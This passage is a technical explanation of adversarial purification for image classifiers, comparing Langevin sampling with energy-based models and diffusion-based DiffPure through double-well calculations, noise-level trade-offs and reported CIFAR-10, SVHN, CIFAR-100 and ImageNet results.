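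The theorem is more useful for explaining the pattern than for certifying any particular purifier. It describes the sampler at a randomly chosen moment of the run, and halving its error bound takes sixteen times as many steps. It also doesn't show which mode the sampler is in, and a purifier has to get the mode right.

### A double well

A one-dimensional energy with two minima shows how far apart the two time scales can be. Let

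U(x) = h(x² − 1)², with h = 10

The minimum at x = 1 stands for cats and the one at x = −1 for dogs. A barrier of height 10 separates them at x = 0, where the density is e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, of its value at the minima.

The curvature at each minimum is 8h = 80. With a step size of τ = 0.01, one Langevin step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by 1 − τ²·80/2 = 0.996. After 250 steps, the displacement is about 37% of its original size.

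Escaping from the well takes far longer, because the noise has to carry the sampler uphill against the gradient. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the proofs of the Eyring–Kramers formula, which gives the mean time to travel from one minimum to the other. In one dimension, with energy U and the noise used here, it is approximately

t = 2π / √(U″(1)·|U″(0)|) · e^(U(0) − U(1))

The curvature at the top of the barrier is −4h = −40, so t is about 2,450. Each Langevin step advances time by τ²/2 = 0.00005, so the mean escape time is about 50 million steps, roughly 200,000 times the relaxation time.

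The following table is for a cat image at x = 1 that an attacker has moved to 0.9. The second column gives the total variation distance between the outputs for the clean and attacked starts. The last column gives the information the output still contains about the starting well, when cats and dogs are equally likely.

| Langevin steps | Distance between clean and attacked outputs | Chance of being in the starting well | Information left about the class |
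|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.3 | almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 1,500 | below 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.9995 bits |
| 50 million | almost 0 | 57% | 0.013 bits |
| 200 million | almost 0 | 50% | almost 0 |

After 100 steps, the output is still noticeably shifted towards where the attacker put the input. After 1,500 steps, it is spread around x = 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and hardly any trace of the attack remains. About one run in 33,000 has crossed from cat to dog. After 200 million steps, the sampler has reached its steady state, and the output is a cat or a dog with equal probability, whatever the input was.

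A defender with this energy could stop anywhere between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand steps with almost the same result. Berglund notes that for small noise the escape time is approximately exponentially distributed, so the risk of crossing is about the same in every stretch of equal length. Running ten times longer than necessary makes a crossing about ten times as likely, but the risk here is still small.

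This wide margin depends on the barrier height h. For this family of energies, the escape time is about 8.9e^h times the relaxation time. With h = 5, relaxation takes about 500 steps and escape about 660,000, so the ratio drops from 200,000 to 1,300. With h = 20, escape takes more than 500 billion steps. The height matters relative to the noise, and on this scale a difference of one unit of energy changes the probability by a factor of e.

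In an image space, the escape time depends on the curvature of the energy as well as the height of the barrier. The multidimensional version of the formula compares the curvatures at the lowest pass between two modes with those at the bottom of the starting mode. Smaller curvatures at the pass make it wider, so more paths can use it. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 energy is 1% more sharply curved at the pass than at the bottom in each of the 3,071 directions across the path. Together, these differences make the escape time about 4 million times longer. If the curvatures are 1% smaller instead, escape is about 5 million times faster. A defender therefore cannot calculate a safe run length from the barrier height alone and has to test it by sampling.

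*EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) divides runs of real energy-based models by purpose. Runs of about 20 to 200 steps are best for generating images, defence needs about 1,000 to 3,000, and estimating the density properly takes 50,000 or more. The paper's defensive models preserve an image's appearance for a few thousand steps but eventually produce defective pictures. The purifier can still work because it never reaches the model's steady state, which would be useless for classification. This weakens the original justification for the method, since the guarantee for a sampler near its steady state no longer applies. The defence has to rely on mixing within one mode instead.

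### What the classifier sees after a middle-length run

Suppose a run is long enough to mix fully within whichever mode it enters, but too short to leave it. The distribution of its output is then

P_x = Σ q_m(x) · p_m

where the sum runs over the modes, p_m is the learned density restricted to mode m, and q_m(x) is the probability that a run from x settles in that mode. Everything the output still reveals about the image is contained in these probabilities. Because the modes do not overlap, the distance between the outputs for a clean and an attacked image is

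TV(P_x, P_{x+δ}) = ½ Σ |q_m(x) − q_m(x + δ)|

The expected classifier becomes F(x) = Σ q_m(x) · F_m, where F_m is the classifier's average score over mode m. The classifier contributes only a fixed set of scores for each mode, and the sampler determines how much weight each set gets for each image.

Full mixing within the mode wipes out the particular pixel patterns the classifier is sensitive to, so an attacker can no longer exploit them. But the attacker can still try to change q_m by moving the image to where the sampler is more likely to settle in another mode. Such places must exist, by the path argument, because the probabilities for a cat and a truck differ and so must change somewhere between them. The defence succeeds if the attacker can't reach those places from natural images and if each mode belongs to a single class.

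### Whether modes match classes

Training an energy-based model on unlabelled images does not directly encourage it to form one mode per class. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu, 2018) maps the modes of several learned energies to see what they contain. The method adds a pull towards a known energy minimum and tests whether a sampler started at another minimum can reach it. With a suitable pull, the sampler crosses the small bumps within a metastable region but not the larger barriers around it, so minima it can connect belong to the same region.

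One energy was trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with about 500 examples of each, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. The digits 0 and 3 each had one region. The 1s formed two regions, split by which way they leaned, and the 2s formed three. Two other stable regions did not represent any digit. When the searches started from the outputs of a generator network instead of random images, all but one of the regions contained recognisable digits.

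Spreading a class over several modes does no harm by itself. If the classifier labels both kinds of 1 correctly, a run that passes from one to the other changes the handwriting but not the answer. In the mapped energy, however, the lowest barrier around the left-leaning 1s led to the 3s, and the lowest barrier around the right-leaning 1s led to a form of 2. Judging by barrier heights alone, a run that continued too long would turn a 1 into another digit before turning it into the other kind of 1. Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu warn that barrier height is an imperfect guide to how a sampler moves, which is consistent with the effect of a pass's width.

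The stable regions without a digit are more dangerous. A suspect image that settles in one comes out as a kind of image the classifier never saw in training, so the classifier's answer may be arbitrary.

The digit experiment used a sampler that changes one pixel at a time, because energies trained with Langevin sampling had modes too defective for the team to map. That was a warning for purifiers, which use Langevin sampling. Later training methods produced energies whose long-run samples stayed realistic. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* mapped one and found metastable regions that corresponded to recognisable concepts. Hill and colleagues report that in such models the modes line up with the classes of an ordinary classifier without any change to the classifier's training. Their evidence is that the classifier remains accurate on purified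 images. This shows that most images keep their class for the length of the run, but not that every mode contains only one class.

Fine-grained classes are harder to preserve. If two equally common classes share a mode, then after full mixing within that mode the classifier can do no better than chance at telling them apart. If cats and dogs shared a mode in an otherwise perfect CIFAR-10 purifier, accuracy could not exceed 90%. If all the animals shared one mode and all the vehicles another, the limit would be 20%.

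The mapping experiments suggest that a sampler would probably confuse classes that differ only in fine detail, such as similar species of bird, sooner than cats and trucks. Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu conjecture that the stability of a region reflects how easily people can tell its images from others, and they tested this by training a model on patches of ivy at four scales. The two closer views showed distinct leaf shapes and accounted for most of the regions. The two more distant views looked like textures, and each formed regions with little internal structure.

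Results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. With the same purifier settings, Hill and colleagues measured 84.1% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10 and 51.7% on those from CIFAR-100. Part of the gap is unrelated to purification, because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten and is harder for any classifier. But the team suggests that keeping images more stable during sampling could bring significant gains where classification depends on precise details.

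### Classes without a gap between them

Two classes can also be distinguishable with no barrier between them. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, describe cases where the density is highest at the boundary between classes. In these cases, a purifier that moves images towards higher density pushes them towards the boundary, where a little noise can change the label.

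A simple case is two equally common classes with Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ. If μ is no larger than σ, the combined density has a single peak at 0, on the class boundary. At μ = σ, the best classifier is still 84% accurate on the original data. But the energy has only one well, so a sampler has no metastable stage in which it could remove an attack but keep the class.

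Zhang and colleagues add a force that pushes the image towards higher classifier confidence. At each step, the purifier follows the gradient of

log p(x) + λ · log max_y p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for class y and λ sets the strength of the force. They prove in one dimension that an additional push away from the boundary reduces the chance of crossing it during a run. For the two Gaussians with μ = σ, a perfect classifier and λ = 1 create a barrier where there was none, but its height is only 0.5. The density at the boundary is still 61% of its peak value, so a long run would cross easily.

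On CIFAR-10, the method of Zhang and colleagues was 90.0% accurate on clean images and 73.1% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with a budget of 8/255. The diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues scored 89.0% and 70.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra force, because Zhang and colleagues also left out the initial noising stage.

The extra force pushes the image toward whichever class the classifier currently predicts, which is the wrong class for an adversarial example. If the first steps have not weakened the attack, the force can hold the image on the wrong side of the boundary. A defender who already knows the correct label, as is often true for training data, could use the force to keep the sampler in the right class while it mixes much further.

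### Images near a barrier

Even if every mode contains a single class, an image that starts near a barrier may settle on either side. Berglund gives the exact probability in one dimension. For a sampler that starts at x between the minima at −1 and 1, the chance of reaching −1 first is

∫ₓ¹ e^(U(y)) dy / ∫₋₁¹ e^(U(y)) dy

In the double well with h = 10, a run that starts at 0.3 reaches the cat minimum first about 97% of the time. The chance is 89% from 0.2, 73% from 0.1, and 50% from the top of the barrier. An attacker who can shift the start by 0.2 barely affects a typical cat at x = 1, since a run from 0.8 still reaches the cat minimum first more than 99.99% of the time. The same shift moves a borderline cat from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces its chance of coming out as a cat from 73% to 27%.

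Averaging over many runs classifies a borderline image correctly only if most runs give the right class. Once the attack has reduced the probability of the right class to 27%, more runs make the wrong answer more certain.

Such cases may not be rare in CIFAR-10, even though an attack of 8/255 covers less than a third of the way to the midpoint between the closest training images of different classes. The barriers of a learned energy need not lie at the midpoints. Like a classifier, the network that computes the energy may be very sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, so the edge of a mode could be much closer to a natural image than the nearest image of another class is.

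Robust accuracy can drop because the run was too short to remove the attack, even though the image stayed in the correct mode. More steps could help in that case. The attack may also have pushed the image into the wrong mode, where more steps would do little until the sampler began to forget the class. The purified images could help distinguish these failures. If a cat still looks like a cat but gets the wrong label, that suggests the attack survived. If it now looks like a dog, the image has crossed a barrier into the wrong mode.

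## Long Langevin runs with energy-based models in experiments

The first experiments with energy-based purifiers ran the sampler for about 10 steps. In the Gaussian example with κ = 100, 95% of an attack remains after that many steps, so theory gives little reason to expect such a purifier to work. Longer runs required training the models differently.

### Early tests with about 10 steps

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (first released as *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*), used a single network as both purifier and classifier. The network computes an energy for an image under each class and predicts the class with the lowest energy. They attacked these energies with 20 steps of PGD, then ran 10 sampling steps on the image before classifying it. The classifier was weak to begin with, at 49.6% accuracy on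 CIFAR-10. Yoon and colleagues list its accuracy as 48.7% on clean images and 37.5% under an attack that ignores the purifier.

Long runs of Du and Mordatch's model gave oversaturated images, which was a reason to confine the sampler to within 0.03 of the input. About 10% of the objects changed even in short runs from unaltered test images, and about 30% changed in runs from corrupted images.

But an attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 shifts pixel values by 0.031, so the limit stops the sampler just short of the clean image. After a smaller attack, the sampler can reach the clean image, but it can also reach images that are further from the clean image than the attacked one is. The attacker also knows in advance which small region the purified image will come from, and can look for a region where the classifier is mostly wrong.

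Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from a much better classifier. If f_y(x) is its score for class y, they define the energy as

U(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

and train the network to classify images and to model their density at the same time. It reached 92.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. As a purifier it did poorly. Yoon and colleagues list 75.5% on clean images and 23.8% under an attack that ignores the purifier.

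The shared network may be part of the problem. An attack that greatly raises the score of a wrong class also lowers U, which makes the attacked image more likely under the model, so the sampler has little tendency to move it back. Mirza and colleagues later measured this drop in energy for untargeted attacks on other classifiers.

### Why most energy-based models fail in long runs

Running these samplers for longer would not have helped, because most energy-based models produce unrealistic images in long runs. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* attributes this to training, which adjusts the network until real and sampled images have the same average energy. This can happen whether or not the sampler is near its steady state, and the training curve can look normal either way.

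Suppose that during training the sampler always starts from random noise and runs for L steps with little noise added at each step. The network can then match the energies by making the slope v just steep enough to carry the sampler from noise to realistic images, a distance R, in the steps available:

L · (τ²/2) · v ≈ R

The sampler moves in almost a straight line and produces good pictures at step L because training has tuned the energy slope for a run of that length. If the run continues, the sampler moves further downhill, past the realistic images to ones with much lower energy, which for photographs are the oversaturated pictures. Training with more steps does not fix this, because the slope becomes proportionally gentler.

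A two-dimensional test in the same paper shows the size of the error. The data had a standard deviation of 0.15 in their narrowest direction, so the slope of a correct energy there is typically about 1/0.15, or 7. The sampler made 100 steps with τ = 0.01, so it needed an average slope of 200 to bring a sample in from a distance of 1, about 30 times the correct slope. The short-run samples resembled the data, but the learned density had collapsed into sharp peaks.

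Training can also fail in the opposite way. If the sampler starts from real images and adds little noise, it is close to plain gradient descent, and its samples soon have lower energy than the real images. Training then flattens the energy until it is the same everywhere.

### Training a realistic steady state

The remedy is convergent training, in which the sampler gets close to its steady state before each network update. The Langevin noise must be strong enough that the network's slope has to balance it. For 32 × 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1, a τ of about 0.015 worked.

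The researchers kept a bank of 10,000 sampled images, because starting from random noise each time would take about 20,000 steps per update. For each update they took 100 images from the bank, ran 500 more steps on them and put them back. Each image was used about once every 100 updates, so after 10,000 updates it had gone through about 50,000 steps.

These steps amount to one long run only if the network barely changes in the meantime, so the choice of optimiser matters. Adam, which adapts the step size for each network weight, trained quickly and gave good short-run images, but it seemed to prevent a realistic steady state. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a low learning rate produced a realistic steady state.

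Hill and colleagues trained their purifier with Adam for the first 50,000 updates, to learn recognisable images quickly, and then with SGD at half the learning rate for another 100,000, to stabilise the long runs. Each update used 100 Langevin steps with τ = 0.01, starting from a bank of samples initialised as noise.

Energy-based models with a realistic steady state still produce lower-quality images than models trained for short runs. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. Their best CIFAR-10 model for short runs scored 22.1, while a model trained for stability scored 49.2 after 100,000 steps and 51.7 after a million. Other kinds of generative model, including one related to diffusion models, also drifted to unrealistic images when Hill and colleagues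 sampled from them at a constant noise level for 100,000 steps.

### The CIFAR-10 tests

Hill and colleagues' 2020 defence used an energy-based model trained on unlabelled images and a classifier trained separately on ordinary labelled ones. Each purification run took 1,500 Langevin steps, and the system averaged the classifier's scores over 150 runs. Classifying one small image therefore takes 225,000 evaluations of the energy gradient.

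The main attack combined BPDA with EOT at a budget of 8/255. It took 50 PGD steps, averaging the gradient over 15 purification runs at each step, and used five random restarts. Whenever the average prediction over the 15 runs was wrong, the evaluators purified the image another 150 times and counted the attack as successful only if the prediction was still wrong.

Purification lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 84.1%. Accuracy was 78.9% against an attack on the classifier alone and 54.9% against BPDA with EOT. In 2026, however, Du, Hill and Cai used exact gradients to reduce the accuracy of a close variant to about 6%.

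At the time, 54.9% was a striking accuracy for a classifier with ordinary training. BPDA had reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8%. An improved form of adversarial training reached 56.4%, and another that used extra unlabelled images reached 62.5%.

Hill and colleagues tested a stronger version of the same attack on 1,000 images, using 1,000 steps and 20 runs per gradient. Most successes came within the first 50 steps, with a few more over the next several hundred, some probably due to chance. Averaging over more than 20 to 30 runs did not improve the attack further. These checks make it unlikely that the attack was limited only by computing time. They could not detect an error in the BPDA gradient itself, because every version of the attack used the same approximation.

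Hill and colleagues also varied the attack budget. Their purifier was more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues over a range of medium-sized per-pixel budgets, and much more robust when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the purifier's training, which does not prepare it for any particular kind of attack.

### How many steps the defence needed

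With up to 100 steps, the purifier provided almost no robustness. Accuracy under attack then rose with the number of steps and levelled off near 2,000 steps. This roughly matches the Gaussian example with κ = 100, in which 61% of an attack remains after 100 steps and 0.05% after 1,500. One would also expect a plateau from a sampler that has mixed within a mode and rarely leaves it.

However, even at 1,500 steps, accuracy was 29 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Either the run was too short to remove the attack's effect, or the attack was pushing images into the wrong mode. Some of the robustness gained from extra steps may also reflect a weaker attack, because BPDA's approximation of the gradient becomes less accurate as the run gets longer.

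Hill and colleagues also tried models without convergent training, but they were not useful purifiers. Short runs gave no significant protection with any model. In longer runs, the non-convergent models' sampling paths were too unstable to preserve the image, so no run length removed the attack while keeping the class.

### SVHN and CIFAR-100

The team used the same purifier and attack settings on two other datasets. The table compares the results with those of standard adversarial training, all at 8/255.

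| Dataset | Purifier, clean | Purifier, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.2% | 67.6% | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 54.9% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 26.1% | 59.6% | 25.5% |

Under attack, the purifier's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 17 points on the SVHN house-number dataset to less than 1 on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy on clean images is also 8 points lower. The loss of fine distinctions between classes may explain part of this, but the attack also removed a larger share of correct answers on harder datasets under both defences. The share rose from 27% on SVHN to 35% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100 for the purifier, and from 44% to 48% and 57% for adversarial training.

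### Replacing the long run with noise and a few steps

Yoon and colleagues considered more than 1,000 steps per image impractical. They reasoned that removing an attack resembles denoising, and so used a score network. Their purifier follows the score without adding noise along the way:

x ← x + α · s(x)

An automatic rule sets the step size α, and the process stops once the score is small. In the paper's tests, this method raised accuracy within a few steps, much faster than Langevin sampling did.

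The first version involved no randomness. It scored 90.6% on clean images and 76.9% under BPDA, but only 47.6% under SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients. SPSA estimates how to change the image by comparing the system's outputs for many randomly altered copies, 1,280 in this case. An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, so the BPDA result was misleading. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is another of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

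Yoon and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the image once, before the denoising steps, and averaged over 10 runs. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the purifier scored 86.1% on clean images, 70.0% under BPDA with EOT and 80.8% under SPSA. On CIFAR-100 it reached 39.7% under BPDA, compared with the 26.1% of Hill and colleagues. The amount of noise made a large difference on CIFAR-10:

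| Noise standard deviation | Clean images | Attack on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

Noise of 0.10, about three times the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel value, was enough to defend against an attacker who ignored the purifier. At that noise level, an attacker who took the purifier into account still succeeded on more than half of all images. Raising the noise above 0.25 mostly reduced accuracy on clean images.

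The forgetting argument does not explain why this purifier worked. If an attack shifts every pixel value by 8/255, adding noise with standard deviation 0.25 still leaves a total variation distance of 0.9995 between the clean and attacked versions. The denoising steps add no randomness to bring the two closer, although they may discard some of the difference. The protection must come mostly from the score network and classifier being insensitive to some changes in the image, and an attacker can search for changes that do affect them.

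The attack had probably not reached its full strength either, because accuracy was still falling as the attacker used more purification runs per gradient. It was 76.5% with one run, 70.0% with 15 and 67.6% with 50, the largest number tested.

### Training only for runs of middle length

*EBM Life Cycle* kept the Langevin sampler but relaxed the demands on training. The 2020 model was stable for 100,000 steps or more, while the defence used fewer than 2,000. The extra stability made it hard to move to larger datasets, because a bank of images that training never replaces cannot represent the variety of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its images gradually deteriorate.

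Hill and colleagues therefore replaced images in the bank with new ones from a pretrained generator network. Each training update ran 100 Langevin steps on its images and then replaced each one with 5% probability, so an image went through 2,000 steps on average. Du and Mordatch had also restarted 5% of their samples, but from random noise, which trains the energy to turn noise into pictures. A purifier must keep realistic pictures realistic, and restarting from such pictures trains the energy to do this. Hill and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate late in training, because images had become defective after 1,500 steps when they didn't.

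On CIFAR-10, the new model scored 79.0% on clean images, down from 84.1% for the earlier one, and 56.7% under BPDA with EOT, up from 54.9%. The new model made training more efficient, but not the defence itself, which still took 1,500 steps.

The new training method made an ImageNet purifier possible. The purifier ran for 200 steps on 224 × 224 images before they went to a normally trained classifier. Accuracy was 68.4% on clean images and 41.8% under attack, but the attack budget was only 2/255, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget. When the team increased the attack from 50 to 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 32 runs, accuracy on a sample of 1,600 images fell to 38%.

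Two low-compute forms of adversarial training scored about 43% on ImageNet, and the best adversarially trained network in the paper's comparison reached 58.6% at 4/255. The purifier scored close to the first two and well below the best network. It is also a poor test of the forgetting argument because its run was short. In the Gaussian example with κ = 100, 37% of an attack remains after 200 steps.

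## Diffusion purifiers and the choice of noise level

Yoon and colleagues had shown that adding noise once and then denoising could replace a long Langevin run. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with a diffusion model, which has learned to denoise at each noise level. Its main setting is the noise level t*, which has to be high enough to remove the attack but low enough that the purified image still shows the same thing as the original.

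### How DiffPure purifies an image

DiffPure rescales the pixel values of a suspect image to run from −1 to 1. It then adds noise up to level t* in a single calculation, however high t* is. Finally, it runs the reverse process from t* back to 0 in steps of 0.001 and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

At t* = 0.1, the reverse process takes 100 network evaluations, compared with 1,500 for the Langevin purifier of Hill and colleagues. Processing a CIFAR-10 image still took 10.6 seconds on one GPU, while the classifier alone took 0.055 seconds.

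Nie and colleagues also tried two other samplers with the same diffusion model. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, DiffPure was 70.6% accurate, compared with 39.9% for a version with a deterministic reverse process and 38.5% for Langevin sampling that used only the push for clean images. All three were 87% to 91% accurate on clean images. They credit DiffPure's lead to its randomness and its use of many noise levels. Part of the lead may come from the attack, because randomness also makes gradients harder to use. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8% with a stronger attack.

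### Two theorems that point in opposite directions

Let p_t and q_t be the densities of clean and attacked images after noising to level t. The first DiffPure theorem gives the rate at which the KL divergence between them changes:

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½β(t) · E‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² ≤ 0

The average is over x drawn from p_t. The divergence keeps falling until the two densities are equal. This is the data processing inequality again, with the rate of decrease made explicit.

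The proof does not require q to be a density of attacked images. If p is the density of cat images and q the density of truck images, noising brings them together by the same formula. At t* = 1, hardly any of the input remains, so the reverse process generates a new image from the learned density. With this full mixing, accuracy on ten balanced classes falls to about 10%.

The theorem also applies to the overall distribution of images, without their labels. Suppose an attacker with an unlimited budget replaced every cat picture with a dog picture and vice versa. If the two classes were equally common, the overall density of images would not change. The divergence would be zero before any noise was added, yet the classifier would get every cat and dog wrong.

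The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With γ = ½∫β(s)ds, taken from 0 to t*, it gives

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C·√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C_s·γ

with any chosen probability below 1. C depends on that probability and on the dimension, and C_s is twice the largest length that the network's score can have. The last two terms grow with t*.

For CIFAR-10, the bound is too loose to guarantee much. With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the middle term is about 27.5, eight times the length of a full 8/255 attack. The score of an image at that noise level has a length of about 170, which adds at least 19. With a total of about 50, pixel values could change by an average of 0.9, nearly half their range.

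The bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged. Going by the first theorem alone, t* = 1 would be best. Together, the two results explain the trade-off, but neither gives the best noise level.

### How much of the attack the noise hides

The usual schedule raises β from 0.1 to 20 in a straight line. Lee and Kim use it in its discrete form, 1,000 steps with β from 0.0001 to 0.02. The factor α(t), which sets how much of the image remains, is then

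α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²)

Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 doubles every length, so an attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a length of 3.48. Noising shrinks it by a factor of √α and adds noise with standard deviation √(1 − α) in every direction. Measured in standard deviations of that noise, the attack shifts the noised image by

r = ‖δ‖ · √(α / (1 − α))

After noising, the total variation distance between the clean and attacked images is 2Φ(r/2) − 1, as in the Langevin example. The last column of the table gives this distance for two photographs that differ by 0.5 in every pixel value, a quarter of the range.

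| Noise level t* | Noise per pixel value | Shift caused by the attack, r | Distance between clean and attacked images | Distance between two photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 10.2 | 0.9999997 | almost 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 2.8 | 0.84 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.99995 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

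Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for their main CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. This noise is about five times as large as the attack's change to any pixel value, yet the noised clean and attacked images remain almost perfectly distinguishable. Reducing the overall difference between the two images to one standard deviation of the noise requires t* = 0.5, which leaves only 28% of the image's original contrast.

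The reverse process uses only the noised image and fresh randomness, so it can't make the clean and attacked images easier to tell apart than they were after noising. At t* = 0.5, this gives a weak guarantee against a full-budget attack: a classifier that is right in 90% of runs on the clean image is right in at least 51% of runs on the attacked one. At t* = 0.1, there is practically no guarantee. Certificates for smaller perturbations use similar calculations.

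Larger images make the problem worse, because the attack's length grows with the square root of the number of pixels. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15 against attacks with a budget of 4/255. With the same schedule, such an attack shifts the noised image by more than 20 standard deviations. Noise alone therefore does not explain DiffPure's results on either dataset, and the denoiser must remove most of the attack.

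### What the denoiser removes

An example that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients shows how this could work. They take data with a Gaussian distribution, for which the reverse process has an exact solution. If the data have standard deviation σ in some direction, one round of noising and denoising leaves this share of a perturbation in that direction:

σ²α / (σ²α + 1 − α)

The denoiser treats a displacement as noise if real images hardly vary in that direction, and as content if they vary a lot. The last column below covers four consecutive short rounds, each at t* = 0.03.

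| Spread of the data, σ | One round at t* = 0.1 | One round at t* = 0.5 | Four rounds at t* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.09% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.8% | 61% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 95% |

As with Langevin sampling, random damage mostly disappears, but an attacker who knows the purifier can perturb the image along the wide directions. With σ = 1, 90% of such a perturbation survives a round at t* = 0.1. The denoiser leaves most of it in place because real images also vary in this way.

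A small remainder can also be detectable. If all directions had σ = 0.1, a round at t* = 0.1 would leave only 8% of the attack. But the purified images would vary so little from run to run that the total variation distance between the clean and attacked outputs would still be 0.83.

### When the class changes

An image's class usually depends on large features, which survive more noise than fine detail does. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied this with layered artificial data, in which the class determines large features and these determine smaller ones. They added noise to samples up to a level t, then reversed the process. As t increased, the chance of recovering the class dropped suddenly at a threshold, while small features changed gradually over the whole range. Experiments on ImageNet images,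 using a diffusion model that was not given the class, showed the same pattern. Above the threshold, the new image could belong to another class and still contain small elements of the original image.

Two Gaussian classes show where such a threshold comes from. Let their centres be 10 apart and let each have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. After noising, a perfect reverse process picks a class at random according to the evidence left in the noised image. Averaged over images, the chance of getting the original class back is

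| Noise level t* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class kept | 99.996% | 99.9% | 98% | 88% | 71% | 58% | 50% |

Almost no class information is lost before t* = 0.3, and most of the loss occurs between 0.4 and 0.7. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) calls this transition speciation and estimates its position from the data. The transition occurs at about α(t)Λ = 1, where Λ is the largest variance of the data in any direction. Here Λ is 26, which puts the transition at t = 0.57. When the distance between classes grows with the dimension, the transition moves to higher noise levels but its width stays about the same, so it looks sharper in large images.

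For a purifier, this suggests raising t* until just before the class starts to change. Up to that point, more noise weakens the attack and removes mostly detail. But the threshold may differ between pairs of classes. Cats look more like dogs than like trucks, so it should take less noise to mix up cats and dogs.

Tests by Nie and colleagues on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, fit this. On clean images, raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed accuracy at detecting eyeglasses, from 93.9% to 93.8%, but lowered accuracy at detecting smiles from 89.8% to 87.6%. Robust accuracy against BPDA with EOT rose in both tasks, to 90.6% for eyeglasses and 59.1% for smiles.

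### Choosing the level by experiment

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while its robust accuracy first rose and then fell. At t* = 0.075 it scored 91.0% on clean images and 77.4% under BPDA with EOT. At 0.1 it scored 89.0% and 81.4%. Nie and colleagues report that the best level was 0.075 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, 0.1 for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, and 0.15 for an attack that slightly warps the image. The first two values are probably swapped, because in their main results they use 0.1 for the per-pixel attack and 0.075 for the Euclidean one, and they write that the Euclidean attack needs the least noise.

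These best levels lie well below the transition in the Gaussian example. One reason may be the classifier, which was trained on unpurified photographs and can fail when detail is missing, even if the subject is still recognisable. The other is that the best level depends on the strength of the attack. Lee and Kim used PGD with EOT, with 200 steps and 20 purification runs per gradient, and found the highest robust accuracy near t* = 0.2. With five denoising steps, accuracy under this attack was 44.8% at t* = 0.1 and 50.4% at 0.2. A defender who tunes t* against a weak attack will set it too low, because a low noise level will look sufficient.

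Nie and colleagues also tried drawing t* at random for each run, which makes the purifier harder to predict. Drawing it from between 0.085 and 0.115 gave a robust accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 70.6% for a fixed 0.1, but the difference was about the size of the variation between repeated tests. Widening the range to 0.075 to 0.125 gave 69.2%.

Several short rounds can work better than one long round. In the Gaussian example, four rounds at t* = 0.03 removed more of a perturbation in the narrow directions than one round at 0.1 and preserved more of the wide ones. Lee and Kim used eight rounds for CIFAR-10: four with 30 noising steps out of 1,000, two with 50 and two with 125. Averaging over ten runs per image, they measured 90.2% accuracy on clean images and 55.8% under PGD with EOT, where DiffPure scored nine points lower.

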